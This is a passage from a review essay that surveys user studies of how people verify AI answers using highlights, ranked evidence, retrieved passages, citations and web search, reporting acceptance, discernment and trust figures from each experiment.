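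Students correctly judged 84.5% of the correct answers and 54.8% of the wrong ones with highlights, compared with 78.8% and 72.2% without them. Highlights thus raised false acceptance from about 28% to 45% and lowered discernment from 51 points to 39. Students also decided about a quarter faster with them. Given how much individual students varied, the improvement on correct answers could be chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't. These highlights only linked an answer to its question. A passage that repeats a claim's words offers a similar link, though nobody in this experiment read retrieved passages.

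### Knowing when the evidence is enough

Goyal's participants had to accept or reject every answer. In the user study reported in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), participants could also ask for more evidence or decline to decide. One of the paper's examples has the same two-step structure as Goyal's questions. The claim is that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. To refute it, a reader needs both a sentence that names the band as Forevermore and another that says Forevermore formed in Indianapolis.

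The researchers compared two ways of presenting evidence. In the first, the language model GPT-4o ranked all the candidate sentences, starting with the most relevant, then the one that added most to it, and so on, to avoid repeating the same fact. Readers saw the top sentence and clicked for the next until they were ready to answer. In the second, a language model selected a fixed set of sentences, and readers saw them all at once and could not get more. In both, readers could choose "support", "refute" or "can't decide".

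Five computer-science students each judged 20 claims per method, which makes 100 judgments for each.

| Outcome | Ranked sentences | Selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Can't decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

The selected sets were longer on average but left students undecided far more often. Alt and colleagues take this as a sign that the sets often lacked something necessary. When these students lacked evidence, they mostly held back instead of guessing. Of the 26 failures with selected sets, 23 were "can't decide" and three were wrong verdicts.

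That result is more encouraging than Goyal's, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the third option alone. The students read single sentences instead of paragraphs, had no AI accuracy figure to rely on, and came from the researchers' own institution. Five people are also too few to show much about verifiers in general, although the gap between 94% and 74% is too large to dismiss.

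The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either. Readers of the ranked list could continue until they had everything they needed, while readers of a selected set had only the sentences it contained, so much of the difference in success may come from access to the missing sentences. The comparison of over-reading has a similar problem, because the software decided how many sentences a selected set contained.

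The ranked condition gives better evidence on whether people know when to stop. Claims needed 1.88 sentences on average, by the annotators' count, and students read 2.48. The researchers attribute the extra 0.6 to people wanting a little more assurance. The ranking may account for some of it too. They scored each ranking as

score = 1 / (r − m + 1)

where r is the position at which a reader has seen enough and m is the smallest number of sentences that would do. If the two sentences about *Telos* come first and third, r is 3 and m is 2, so the score is 0.5. GPT-4o's rankings averaged 0.75 on the full set of 1,000 claims, and put a sufficient set right at the top for only 63% of them. Even a perfect judge of sufficiency would sometimes have had to read past the minimum.

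The same rankings did worse on claims that needed several facts, scoring 0.94 when one sentence was enough but 0.51 when a claim needed three or more. The researchers also simulated readers and found that someone who had not seen enough evidence after six sentences would probably have to read many more. A verifier who gives up at that point may be using their time sensibly, even if the evidence is further down the list.

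Other recent experiments also let people avoid a verdict, but for different purposes. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence documents, and let them either use the verdict or "do more research". Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Choosing more research could mean that they thought the AI was wrong or that the evidence was too thin, so it is an imprecise measure of whether people recognise insufficient evidence. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim. Some judged an unnamed source's reliability by whether the text contained statistics, which an irrelevant passage can contain just as easily.

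In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence, without the AI assistant's reasoning or verdict, helped when the assistant was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. The crowdworkers could answer "can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid it and scored it as a mistake.

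Alt and colleagues also counted every "can't decide" as a failure. They had excluded claims that annotators had labelled as lacking enough information, so each claim could be decided from the full list of sentences. But a student with a selected set saw only part of that list, and "can't decide" was the right response if the set was insufficient. If all 23 undecided cases involved insufficient sets, the students responded correctly to the evidence they saw in 97 of 100 judgments, not 74.

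## Experiments with a real retriever that sometimes fails

Si and colleagues used a retriever to select the passages instead of deciding for themselves what a bad passage looks like. The retriever missed some or all of the evidence for 37 of their 200 claims, so participants saw the kind of gaps that a working system produces. However, claims on which a retriever fails may also be harder for people, which makes the results more difficult to interpret.

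### Claims written to fool other people

The claims came from an online game that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) built and described in *Fool Me Twice*. The players were Google employees. Each read a Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false statement about it, and marked one or two pieces of text that showed whether the statement was true. Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out. They could ask for evidence, but they lost points for each piece, and those points went to the claim's author if they still answered correctly. Authors therefore did best with claims that sounded plausible and took several pieces of evidence to check.

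One false claim was that Iceland was last invaded by the United Kingdom, in Operation Fork, after ending its personal union with Denmark. The British did invade, but in 1940, and the union ended in 1944. Someone who reads only about the invasion will find the most striking part of the claim confirmed, and needs to know when the union ended to refute it. False claims like this one are made up mostly of true details, so incomplete evidence can easily look like support.

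Si and colleagues divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group had no evidence, and another had the ten retrieved passages. Two groups read only texts written by ChatGPT, and the fifth read both ChatGPT's text and the passages. Everyone had to answer "true" or "false", and the researchers discouraged them from searching the web.

People without evidence judged 59% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for those with passages (p = 0.0018). Participants with passages took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim. Reading all ten passages in that time would have required about 740 words a minute, roughly three times the usual rate, so most of them must have skimmed or skipped passages. The interface encouraged this by showing only the first passage in full until participants opened the others, so they could easily miss a sentence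 that the retriever had found.

### When part of the evidence was missing

People who were given retrieved passages were less accurate when the passages lacked some of the evidence. Si and colleagues describe the gap as large, both for people who saw only the passages and for those who also saw an explanation.

The group without evidence judged the same claims and did no worse on the 37 poorly covered ones than on the rest. This suggests that those claims were not simply harder, and that the missing evidence caused at least part of the drop.

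The check has two weaknesses. Unassisted accuracy was only 9 points above chance, so it had little room to fall. The check also measures how easily people can guess a verdict from general knowledge, but a claim that is easy to guess can still be hard to check against a text. This matters because the game encouraged authors to avoid the wording of their evidence by showing them which sentences a simple word-matching retriever would select and highlighting the words that revealed the evidence. Evidence that shares few words with a claim is harder for a retriever to find, and probably for a hurried reader too.

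The comparison also depends on few judgments. Each group made 320, and if the claims were spread evenly, about 59 of these concerned claims with incomplete evidence, which gives a standard error of around 6 points. Only about 22 concerned the 14 claims for which the retriever found nothing, which is too few to tell whether partial evidence is better or worse than none, although the two could lead to quite different mistakes.

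The overall accuracy of 73% limits how much of the problem missing evidence can explain. The calculations below give the accuracy on the other 163 claims for three assumed levels of accuracy on the 37 poorly covered ones.

| Assumed accuracy with incomplete evidence | Implied accuracy with complete evidence | Share of all mistakes made with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (same as the unassisted average) | 76% | 72% |
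| 50% (pure guessing) | 78% | 66% |
| 40% (passages mislead) | 80% | 59% |

In all three cases, people made most of their mistakes when the ten passages contained the necessary sentences. A perfect retriever might have raised accuracy from 73% to around 80%. The remaining mistakes would come from people overlooking the right sentence or drawing the wrong conclusion from it, as many of Goyal's participants did even when they had both paragraphs.

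### What participants wrote, and how sure they were

Participants explained their verdicts in their own words, and Si and colleagues sorted the answers. Participants who had both the passages and a correct ChatGPT explanation still reached the wrong verdict 13% of the time, or in about 30 judgments. Si and colleagues attributed 28.6% of these mistakes to insufficient evidence, which is probably only about nine judgments.

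In the same condition, one participant judged a claim about the pop group the Bee Gees to be true, although the passages never mentioned the eleven tours in the claim. The participant seems to have missed this gap, but may have noticed it and guessed, since the only possible verdicts were true or false.

For the 37 poorly covered claims, "not enough information" would usually have been the right response to what was on the screen. Someone who recognised this and guessed would be right about half the time, so accuracy can't show how often people recognised that evidence was missing.

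Low confidence ratings could have shown when people were guessing. Si and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People without evidence gave low ratings throughout. In the groups that had help, confidence in wrong verdicts averaged above 0.6, and people with passages were more confident than people who had only ChatGPT's texts, whether they were right or wrong. Reading the passages seems to have made people more accurate but also surer of their mistakes. But these averages combine claims with complete and incomplete evidence, so confidence may have fallen when evidence was missing, as it did when Goyal's participants saw off-topic paragraphs.

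### When the gap passes into an explanation

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, so a retrieval failure could affect people who never saw a passage. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current ones. Its verdict was correct for 131 of the 163 claims with complete evidence (80.4%) and 25 of the other 37 (67.6%). The gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. A real effect is still plausible because the passages clearly helped the model, which was right about only 59.5% of the claims without them.

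The model was told to say whether the claim was true based on the evidence from Wikipedia, but not that it could answer that the evidence was insufficient. So when the retriever missed a relevant sentence, the model could still write a fluent explanation with a definite verdict. On claims where the explanation was wrong, for whatever reason, people who saw only the explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who saw only the passages.

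Like the human readers, the model probably made most of its mistakes when it had the evidence. Of its 44 wrong verdicts, 32 were on claims for which the retriever had found all the evidence.

Showing the passages beside a wrong explanation raised accuracy only to 43%, not significantly higher than with the explanation alone, possibly because people check less evidence when they have an explanation. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of participants who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also had an explanation.

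Another group in Si's study read two ChatGPT texts for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. This contrastive design reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Overall, people did no better with the two texts than with the passages.

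By design, each participant read an argument for the wrong verdict, and the model sometimes invented facts to support that verdict. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers. The refuting text correctly ranked him fifth, but the supporting text ranked him third and misled some participants. A reader with the relevant passage could have checked his rank, but this group had no passages. Other arguments were easier to dismiss, such as the argument that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim that it has more than 13.

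### Searching with the answer itself

The retriever that Irons and colleagues used in their study from CSIRO, the Australian science agency, had an easier task. It only had to choose three paragraphs from the one news article that an answer supposedly came from. Its query combined the answer with the name of the field, such as "location of the study", so each answer, correct or wrong, had its own set of paragraphs.

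When the query names the correct location, Scotland, BM25 favours paragraphs that mention it. When the query names the wrong one, Alberta, BM25 can match only general words such as "study", so the reader gets three paragraphs that don't mention Alberta, and perhaps one that mentions Scotland.

More detailed wrong answers could help the retriever find the evidence that refutes them. One article described an effort to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. The wrong answer for the main finding was that feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. A search for those words should find the paragraphs about the feeding experiment, which probably contain the real results. The correct answer was that predators robbed 22% of nests instead of 53%, and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%.

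Correct answers with several parts were more vulnerable. For example, the correct list of threats to the capercaillie included pine martens and other predators, changes in spring weather, and the loss of eggs and chicks. If only a fourth paragraph mentioned the weather, a reader would see support for every item except that one.

Irons and colleagues conjecture that people reject answers in this situation. Their main support is that people accepted complex answers less often, a finding from an exploratory analysis. Complex answers may also give people more to disagree with, even when the evidence is complete.

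The false acceptance rates given earlier for this study are derived from its published averages. Acceptance minus accuracy equals the share of judgments in which people accepted a wrong answer, minus the share in which they rejected one. Adding the total share of wrong answers leaves twice the share accepted, so

false acceptance rate = (acceptance − accuracy + share wrong) / (2 × share wrong)

People shown three paragraphs accepted 64.7% of answers and judged 83.1% correctly. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, so these people accepted an estimated 19% of the wrong answers ((64.7 − 83.1 + 30) / 60). People shown the model's explanation accepted 86.5% of all answers and, by the same calculation, about 60% of the wrong ones. If the true share of wrong answers were 28% or 32%, each estimate would change by only about two points.

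The researchers excluded articles for which people had barely used the supporting information, which affects how far these rates apply elsewhere. In the paragraph group, an article counted only if the participant had opened the paragraphs for at least four of its five answers. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links an AI system gave them. The 19% therefore describes people who looked at the evidence, which many ordinary users would not do.

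Participants who saw explanations read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the prompt told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Some of the 60% false acceptance may therefore reflect reasonable trust in a check that the model had not been asked to make. These participants also rated the AI that produced the answers as more trustworthy than participants who saw paragraphs did (5.4 versus 4.3 out of 7).

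### Evidence from web agents

AI agents that carry out tasks on websites create a related problem, because anyone checking the result may face a long record of clicks and pages. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to pick out the pages an agent relied on. The tool reopens those pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant text.

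On 96 tasks, the tool selected 227 pages, of which 80.2% were relevant, and it found 86.3% of all the relevant pages. It therefore selected about 45 irrelevant pages and missed about 29 relevant ones. Some of its highlights were also wrong because the model had confused its own reasoning with the content of the page.

Fourteen people then each did four tasks with the tool and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and source links. Both interfaces also offered the full record of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer themselves.

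| Outcome | With the tool | With source links |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, agent correct | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Right answer submitted, agent wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The tool produced four more right answers in 56 attempts, which could easily be chance, but confidence rose significantly, by more than a point. Higher confidence would be justified if the selected pages let people see for themselves that an answer was right. But Zhang and colleagues also attributed it to some participants checking only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepting the answer without examining whether those steps were correct.

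A participant could notice the agent's mistake and still submit another wrong answer, so the nine failures on wrong agent answers are not all false acceptances. The study doesn't compare tasks where the tool found all the evidence with tasks where it missed some. Participants could open an ordinary browser to look for more evidence, but in half of the attempts that ended in a right answer they never left the tool.

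Some of the agent's mistakes were visible in the evidence. In one task, the agent searched for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park, Michigan, instead of neighbouring Detroit, and the reopened page showed that location. A passage picked because it resembles a claim does not show the reader how someone reached the claim.

The tool can also return no pages. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from its own knowledge without consulting a website. Zhang and colleagues argue that seeing an empty set of evidence would alert users to such cases. This seems right, although the experiment did not test it. Si's retriever always returned ten passages, even for the 14 claims where it found none of the necessary evidence. A retriever that returned only passages above a minimum score would sometimes return nothing, which would give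 users a similar warning, but a high score shows only that a passage resembles the claim.

### Why people might accept in one experiment and reject in another

The evidence that people guess "true" when the passages are insufficient comes mainly from Goyal's experiment, in which participants accepted 61% of wrong answers without the second paragraph. Si's study adds little beyond the Bee Gees example because its accuracy figures do not separate true claims from false ones. The evidence for rejection comes mainly from Irons and colleagues, who found a modest shift, to about 5 points below the share of correct answers.

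The difference probably comes more from the wrong answers than from the people. The wrong answers in the CSIRO study were invented, while Goyal's came from the displayed paragraph. Many of Si's false claims, like the one about Iceland, were probably close to the truth too, so a reader who checked their details against the text would find several that match.

In the CSIRO study, a missing detail was also a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. Suppose 30% of the answers were wrong, and the three paragraphs fully confirmed 85% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. About three quarters of the unconfirmed answers would then be wrong, so it would be sensible to reject them all. Si's participants may not have been able to use missing details this way.

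The instructions may also have contributed. Goyal's participants knew that the AI was usually right, whereas Irons and colleagues told theirs that an AI had generated the dataset and asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. People who think their job is to find errors may need less reason to reject an answer. An answer with several parts also gets a single verdict, so one unsupported part is enough to reject the whole answer.

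No experiment has yet varied these factors separately. A direct test would give everyone the same instructions and vary whether the passages are sufficient and whether a wrong answer is an invention or a misreading of a real source. If the explanation above is correct, incomplete passages would lead people to reject inventions and accept misreadings. A retriever that often misses evidence would then do the most harm when a chatbot attaches a real detail from a real page to the wrong question.

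## Experiments on citations that do not support the answer

In most of the experiments so far, the passages were on the screen or one click away in the same window. Chatbots usually show a link or a small number instead, and many readers never open it. Readers may accept a wrong answer because they take the citation itself as a sign of quality and leave it unread, or because they read the cited page and don't notice that it doesn't support the answer. Getting people to open more links would help only with the first problem.

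### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 crowdworkers each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations, and they rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when participants hovered the mouse over them. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got addresses that the search had returned for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon could cite a page about cooking.

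Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression supports this only weakly. It estimates that having citations added 0.39 points to trust and that random citations reduced this by 0.27, for a net gain of 0.13. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the net gain. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treats ten ratings from the same person as independent.

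A better reason to believe the claim is that relevant and random citations look the same until someone hovers over them, so for people who don't check, a random citation should raise trust about as much as a relevant one. Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). If the whole 0.27-point loss in trust came from those answers, they would have to score about 2.7 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with relevant ones would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Some of the loss is therefore probably due to chance.

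### Why people who checked trusted less

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. The share was 58% among those who saw five citations and 25% among those who saw one. Participants counted as checking a citation if its web address appeared, whether or not they read the page, so these figures are a generous measure of checking.

People who checked more gave lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to. Suppose 20 of 100 readers doubt an answer and rate their trust in it at 6, the other 80 rate theirs at 8.5, and nobody changes their mind after checking. If 10 of the doubters and only 4 of the others check, the checkers' average is 6.7 and everyone else's is 8.2.

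Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead to checking, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fact-checking experiment, where people who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

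When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). Checking may have removed the benefit of the citation, or the people who checked may have been doubtful to begin with. A comparison with relevant citations would help separate these explanations, because participants couldn't know which kind they had before their first check. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't trust later answers any less, which suggests that many either missed the mismatch or didn't hold it against the chatbot.

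### One bad link among several

In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI wrote for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable links and 814 to see the same text without them. The other participants saw different designs, such as answers with uncertain statements highlighted. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the trust score was the average of these five ratings.

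Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7 and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. These effects are small but probably real. Li and Aral tested them by repeatedly reshuffling people between groups and got p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

For seven of the searches, the researchers also made a version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. People who saw links got the bad version for three of these seven answers, chosen at random. Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link (standard error 0.014), a difference that could be due to chance. The true drop is unlikely to be more than about half the gain from having links.

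This result is much stronger evidence about broken links than about off-topic ones. For the two irrelevant links alone, the estimated change was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, so the true effect could be a drop larger than the whole gain. Li and Aral conclude that links build trust even when they are invalid or invented, but they tested one bad link among others, leaving the answer's text and its other links unchanged.

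In a more realistic case, Google itself made the mistake. Its answer on government policies to fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. The researchers left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because it had no version with valid links. But people trusted it significantly more with its links than without them. This is only one answer, but a verifier needs to catch this kind of mismatch.

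People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that these people noticed the bad links. The software counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales, so we can't tell from the data whether people didn't open the bad links or opened them and didn't care.

Neither experiment asked for a verdict, so neither shows that citations made people less accurate. More trust in a correct answer is good. If citations raise trust equally in correct and wrong answers, people may accept more of both, as with the uninformative photographs, and their ability to tell the two apart may hardly change. It is also unclear whether a difference of 0.1 points on one scale or 0.4 on another would change whether anyone accepts an answer.

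*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in which answers users preferred from AI systems that search the web. Citations irrelevant to the claims they accompanied predicted preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim did not significantly predict preference. The citations were not randomly assigned, so answers with many of them may have been more popular for other reasons, such as greater detail. Users also chose the answer they liked better, which was not necessarily the more accurate one.

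### How often people open the evidence

People checking facts for a study open links for more answers than the 10% in Ding's experiment might suggest, but still for a minority. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 crowdworkers answers to factual questions. Half of the answers had three links. Participants opened at least one link for about 26% of those answers, and 189 people never opened any. In a preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud as they worked opened links far more often (64%), perhaps because someone was observing them.

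Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students clicked on only about 12% of references in ChatGPT, the highest rate of the nine. The sample is tiny, but experts report similar habits. In a *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed.

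Participants opened the evidence much more often in Warren and colleagues' experiment than in Kim's. Warren's team put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Between 55% and 83% of each group opened all of it, and only three of the 208 participants opened none. Convenience probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differed. Warren's participants had to decide whether an assessment was ready for release, which may have encouraged them to be careful.

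### Accuracy when the links contradict the answer

Kim's experiment also recorded whether people reached the right answer. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so the pages linked from a wrong answer often contradicted it.

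| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

Discernment was negative without links because the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the correct ones. Links improved discernment by 16 points when there was no explanation and by 8 when there was one. But even with links, people accepted most of the wrong answers.

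Participants saw 616 wrong answers with links and opened at least one link for 154 of them. They accepted about 63% of those 154 answers and about 76% of the wrong answers whose links they left unopened. That is about 97 mistakes after opening a link and 350 without opening any, so participants had not opened the linked evidence in nearly four fifths of the false acceptances.

Making everyone open a link might still have made little difference. If the people who ignored the links had opened them and done as well as those who did, false acceptance would have fallen only from 73% to 63%. Even this may be optimistic, because people who choose to open links may be more careful in general. The 97 mistakes may not all have been misreadings, since someone who opened one of three pages may have closed it after a few seconds or picked a page that didn't settle the question.

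Irrelevant links could affect people differently from Kim's links, since opening them wouldn't reveal the right answer. Kim and colleagues suspect that such links could do harm by making answers look more trustworthy. Testing this would require both Ding's random citations and Kim's measure of accuracy, and neither experiment had both.

### Mistakes after opening the evidence

Other results suggest that misread evidence is a substantial problem too. Goyal's participants had both necessary paragraphs on the screen and still accepted 47% of wrong answers. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who had opened most of their paragraphs still accepted an estimated 19% of wrong answers.

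In Warren's experiment, the group that saw no explanations opened the most evidence but was no better at resisting wrong verdicts. Its participants used 35.5% of the AI's incorrect verdicts, compared with 32.1% and 39.5% in the groups with explanations, and the differences could be chance. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so people who read them may have learned what they needed without opening both documents. Warren and colleagues did not report how often people accepted a wrong verdict after opening all the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often people misread it.

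Participants' comments suggest that some misjudged the evidence by taking statistics as a sign that an unnamed source was reliable. The researchers had removed the names so that people wouldn't simply favour familiar sources, and had told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. One participant still wrote of siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". The researchers did not vary the number of statistics, so the comments don't show how often this changed a verdict.

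Showing readers the specific evidence for a claim, instead of an address, may help them spot errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations for statistics about visitors to shopping websites. For example, hovering over the claim that 31.3% of users abandoned their carts shows how it was calculated from the 67.3% who added something to a cart and the 36% who reached the checkout. In an experiment, 90 crowdworkers rated the accuracy of claims, some of which contained planted errors. They rated the wrong claims lower when they had these citations than when they had computer code or no explanation.

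Ding's citations, by contrast, displayed only a web address when hovered over. A reader can tell from the address that a page is off-topic, but seldom whether it supports the answer. A short calculation is also much easier to check than a web page. Law and colleagues measured perceived accuracy instead of verdicts, so it is uncertain how many wrong claims their participants would have rejected.

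## Experiments in which people searched the open web

People who use a search engine gather their own evidence instead of relying on the links under an answer. The engine still ranks the pages, but their search terms largely determine which pages it finds. Social media companies, civic groups and government agencies advise people to search when they suspect a news story is false.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five studies to test the advice to search online when checking a claim (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, *Nature*, 2023). In every study, searching made people more likely to rate false articles as true.

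### Five studies of popular news articles

The researchers took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no political leaning. American participants read each article on its original site and rated its central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as "could not determine". Those asked to search had to look for evidence from another source and paste in a link to the best they found.

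Most of these articles had no published fact-checks yet, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations to rate them, and a new group of six for the last two studies. The researchers labelled each article with its most common rating.

In study 1, which began in November 2019, people judged articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers randomly chose who would be asked to search. Across 13 false articles, searching raised the share of "true" ratings by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%.

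In study 2, about 1,000 people rated a false article, then searched online and rated it again. The share of "true" ratings rose by 7.1 percentage points. Of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", compared with 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true and changed to "false or misleading". People who had been unsure also moved towards "true" more often than towards "false".

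In study 3, new participants received the same articles three to five months later, after fact-checkers had time to respond, and the rise was 6.6 points. Study 4, in mid-2020, used only articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily, and the rise was 6.7 points. In study 5, in 2021, crowdworkers installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and the rise was 10.7 points. Aslett and colleagues suspect this rise was larger because they could check that people had searched.

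The results of the five studies are not fully independent, because study 2 drew on study 1's control group and study 3 reused study 2's articles. In studies 2 to 4, nobody rated an article twice without searching, so part of the change could have come from being asked to reconsider. That probably doesn't explain all of the change, because study 1 compared separate groups of people and found a similar rise.

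In Study 5, 62% of the people asked to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the control group, probably because the searchers' extension was awkward to use. Those who finished were similar in age, income and other measured traits, but they may have differed in patience or trust.

The labels are also uncertain. Agreement among the fact-checkers was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers kept only the false articles that would still be labelled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they reanalysed. The effect was weakest for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Searching seems to have misled people mainly about articles that experts also found hard to judge.

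### What the search results contained

The browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. The researchers counted a site as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, scored it below 60. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

An unreliable site in the results was therefore a sign that the article was false. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.38, or about 0.4, should lower a verifier's belief in the article from 50% to about 28%. But people seem to have done the opposite. Searchers were more likely than people who hadn't searched to believe a false article when at least 10% of their results came from unreliable sites, and about as likely when every result came from a site with a NewsGuard score above 85. Ordinary readers don't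 see these scores, so an unreliable site that repeats the story may look to them like independent confirmation.

Search results from sites that NewsGuard rated very reliable did not reduce belief in false articles. NewsGuard rates whole sites, not individual pages, so many of these results could have been off-topic. For example, a reliable newspaper's report on food prices may not address the claim in a false article. But the researchers did not record whether each page addressed the claim.

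Aslett and colleagues say that this comparison can't establish cause, because they randomly chose who searched but not what the search returned. The same pattern would appear if searching raised everyone's belief by about ten points and sceptical people wrote queries that returned better results. Sceptics would then match the control group's average, and more trusting people would be well above it. The random assignment supports the claim that searching raised belief, but it doesn't show that poor results were the reason.

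### Data voids

Researchers call a search query a data void if little reliable material exists for it and unreliable pages fill the results. False news stories often lead to data voids because low-quality sites copy the stories from one another, while mainstream outlets may never cover them and fact-checkers examine only a small share. The copies also use distinctive phrases that reliable outlets avoid, and some publishers plant these phrases deliberately.

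One false article in study 5 warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates had left the United States facing an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Including that one word from the headline was enough to change the kind of evidence people saw. This example is probably based on a few dozen searches, since participants made 930 searches about 17 false articles.

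Copying the whole headline or the article's web address had a similar effect. At least one unreliable site appeared in 77% of those searches, compared with 21% of the others. Some of the difference came from the search engine returning the original article, which was the only unreliable result in about a fifth of the searches that used copied text. When the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

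People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy a headline or web address into their search. Only about 9% of searches contained copied text of this kind, and these made up roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. Advice against pasting headlines would not prevent most of these unreliable results unless people also stopped using the headline's distinctive words.

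Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, examined the use of headline words in 765 queries from study 5, all about misleading articles. People who came to believe the article used many of the headline's words throughout their search. Those who rejected it used fewer from the start, and fewer still in later queries. They also made slightly more queries, 1.82 on average compared with 1.53.

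The search results people saw differed less than the idea of a data void might suggest. Their average NewsGuard score was 87.3 for people who rejected the article and 82.9 for those who believed it. Both averages are far above the cut-off of 60, so even people who reached the wrong verdict usually saw mostly reputable sites. One or two confirming pages may have been enough to convince them, or they may have misread the reliable ones. The data don't show whether either explanation is right because they don't include which results people clicked.

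As with the people who checked citations, those who already had doubts may have searched differently. To separate the effect of a query's wording from that of the person searching, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries for the same 17 articles. Queries based on different parts of an article returned results of different quality, and weak first queries improved when the model revised them using the full page of results. The researchers also tried to teach people better search habits through prompts on a search page, but these had little effect.

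### More belief or worse judgment?

Searching also raised belief in true articles. The table compares the two effects, with standard errors for discernment approximated from the published p-values.

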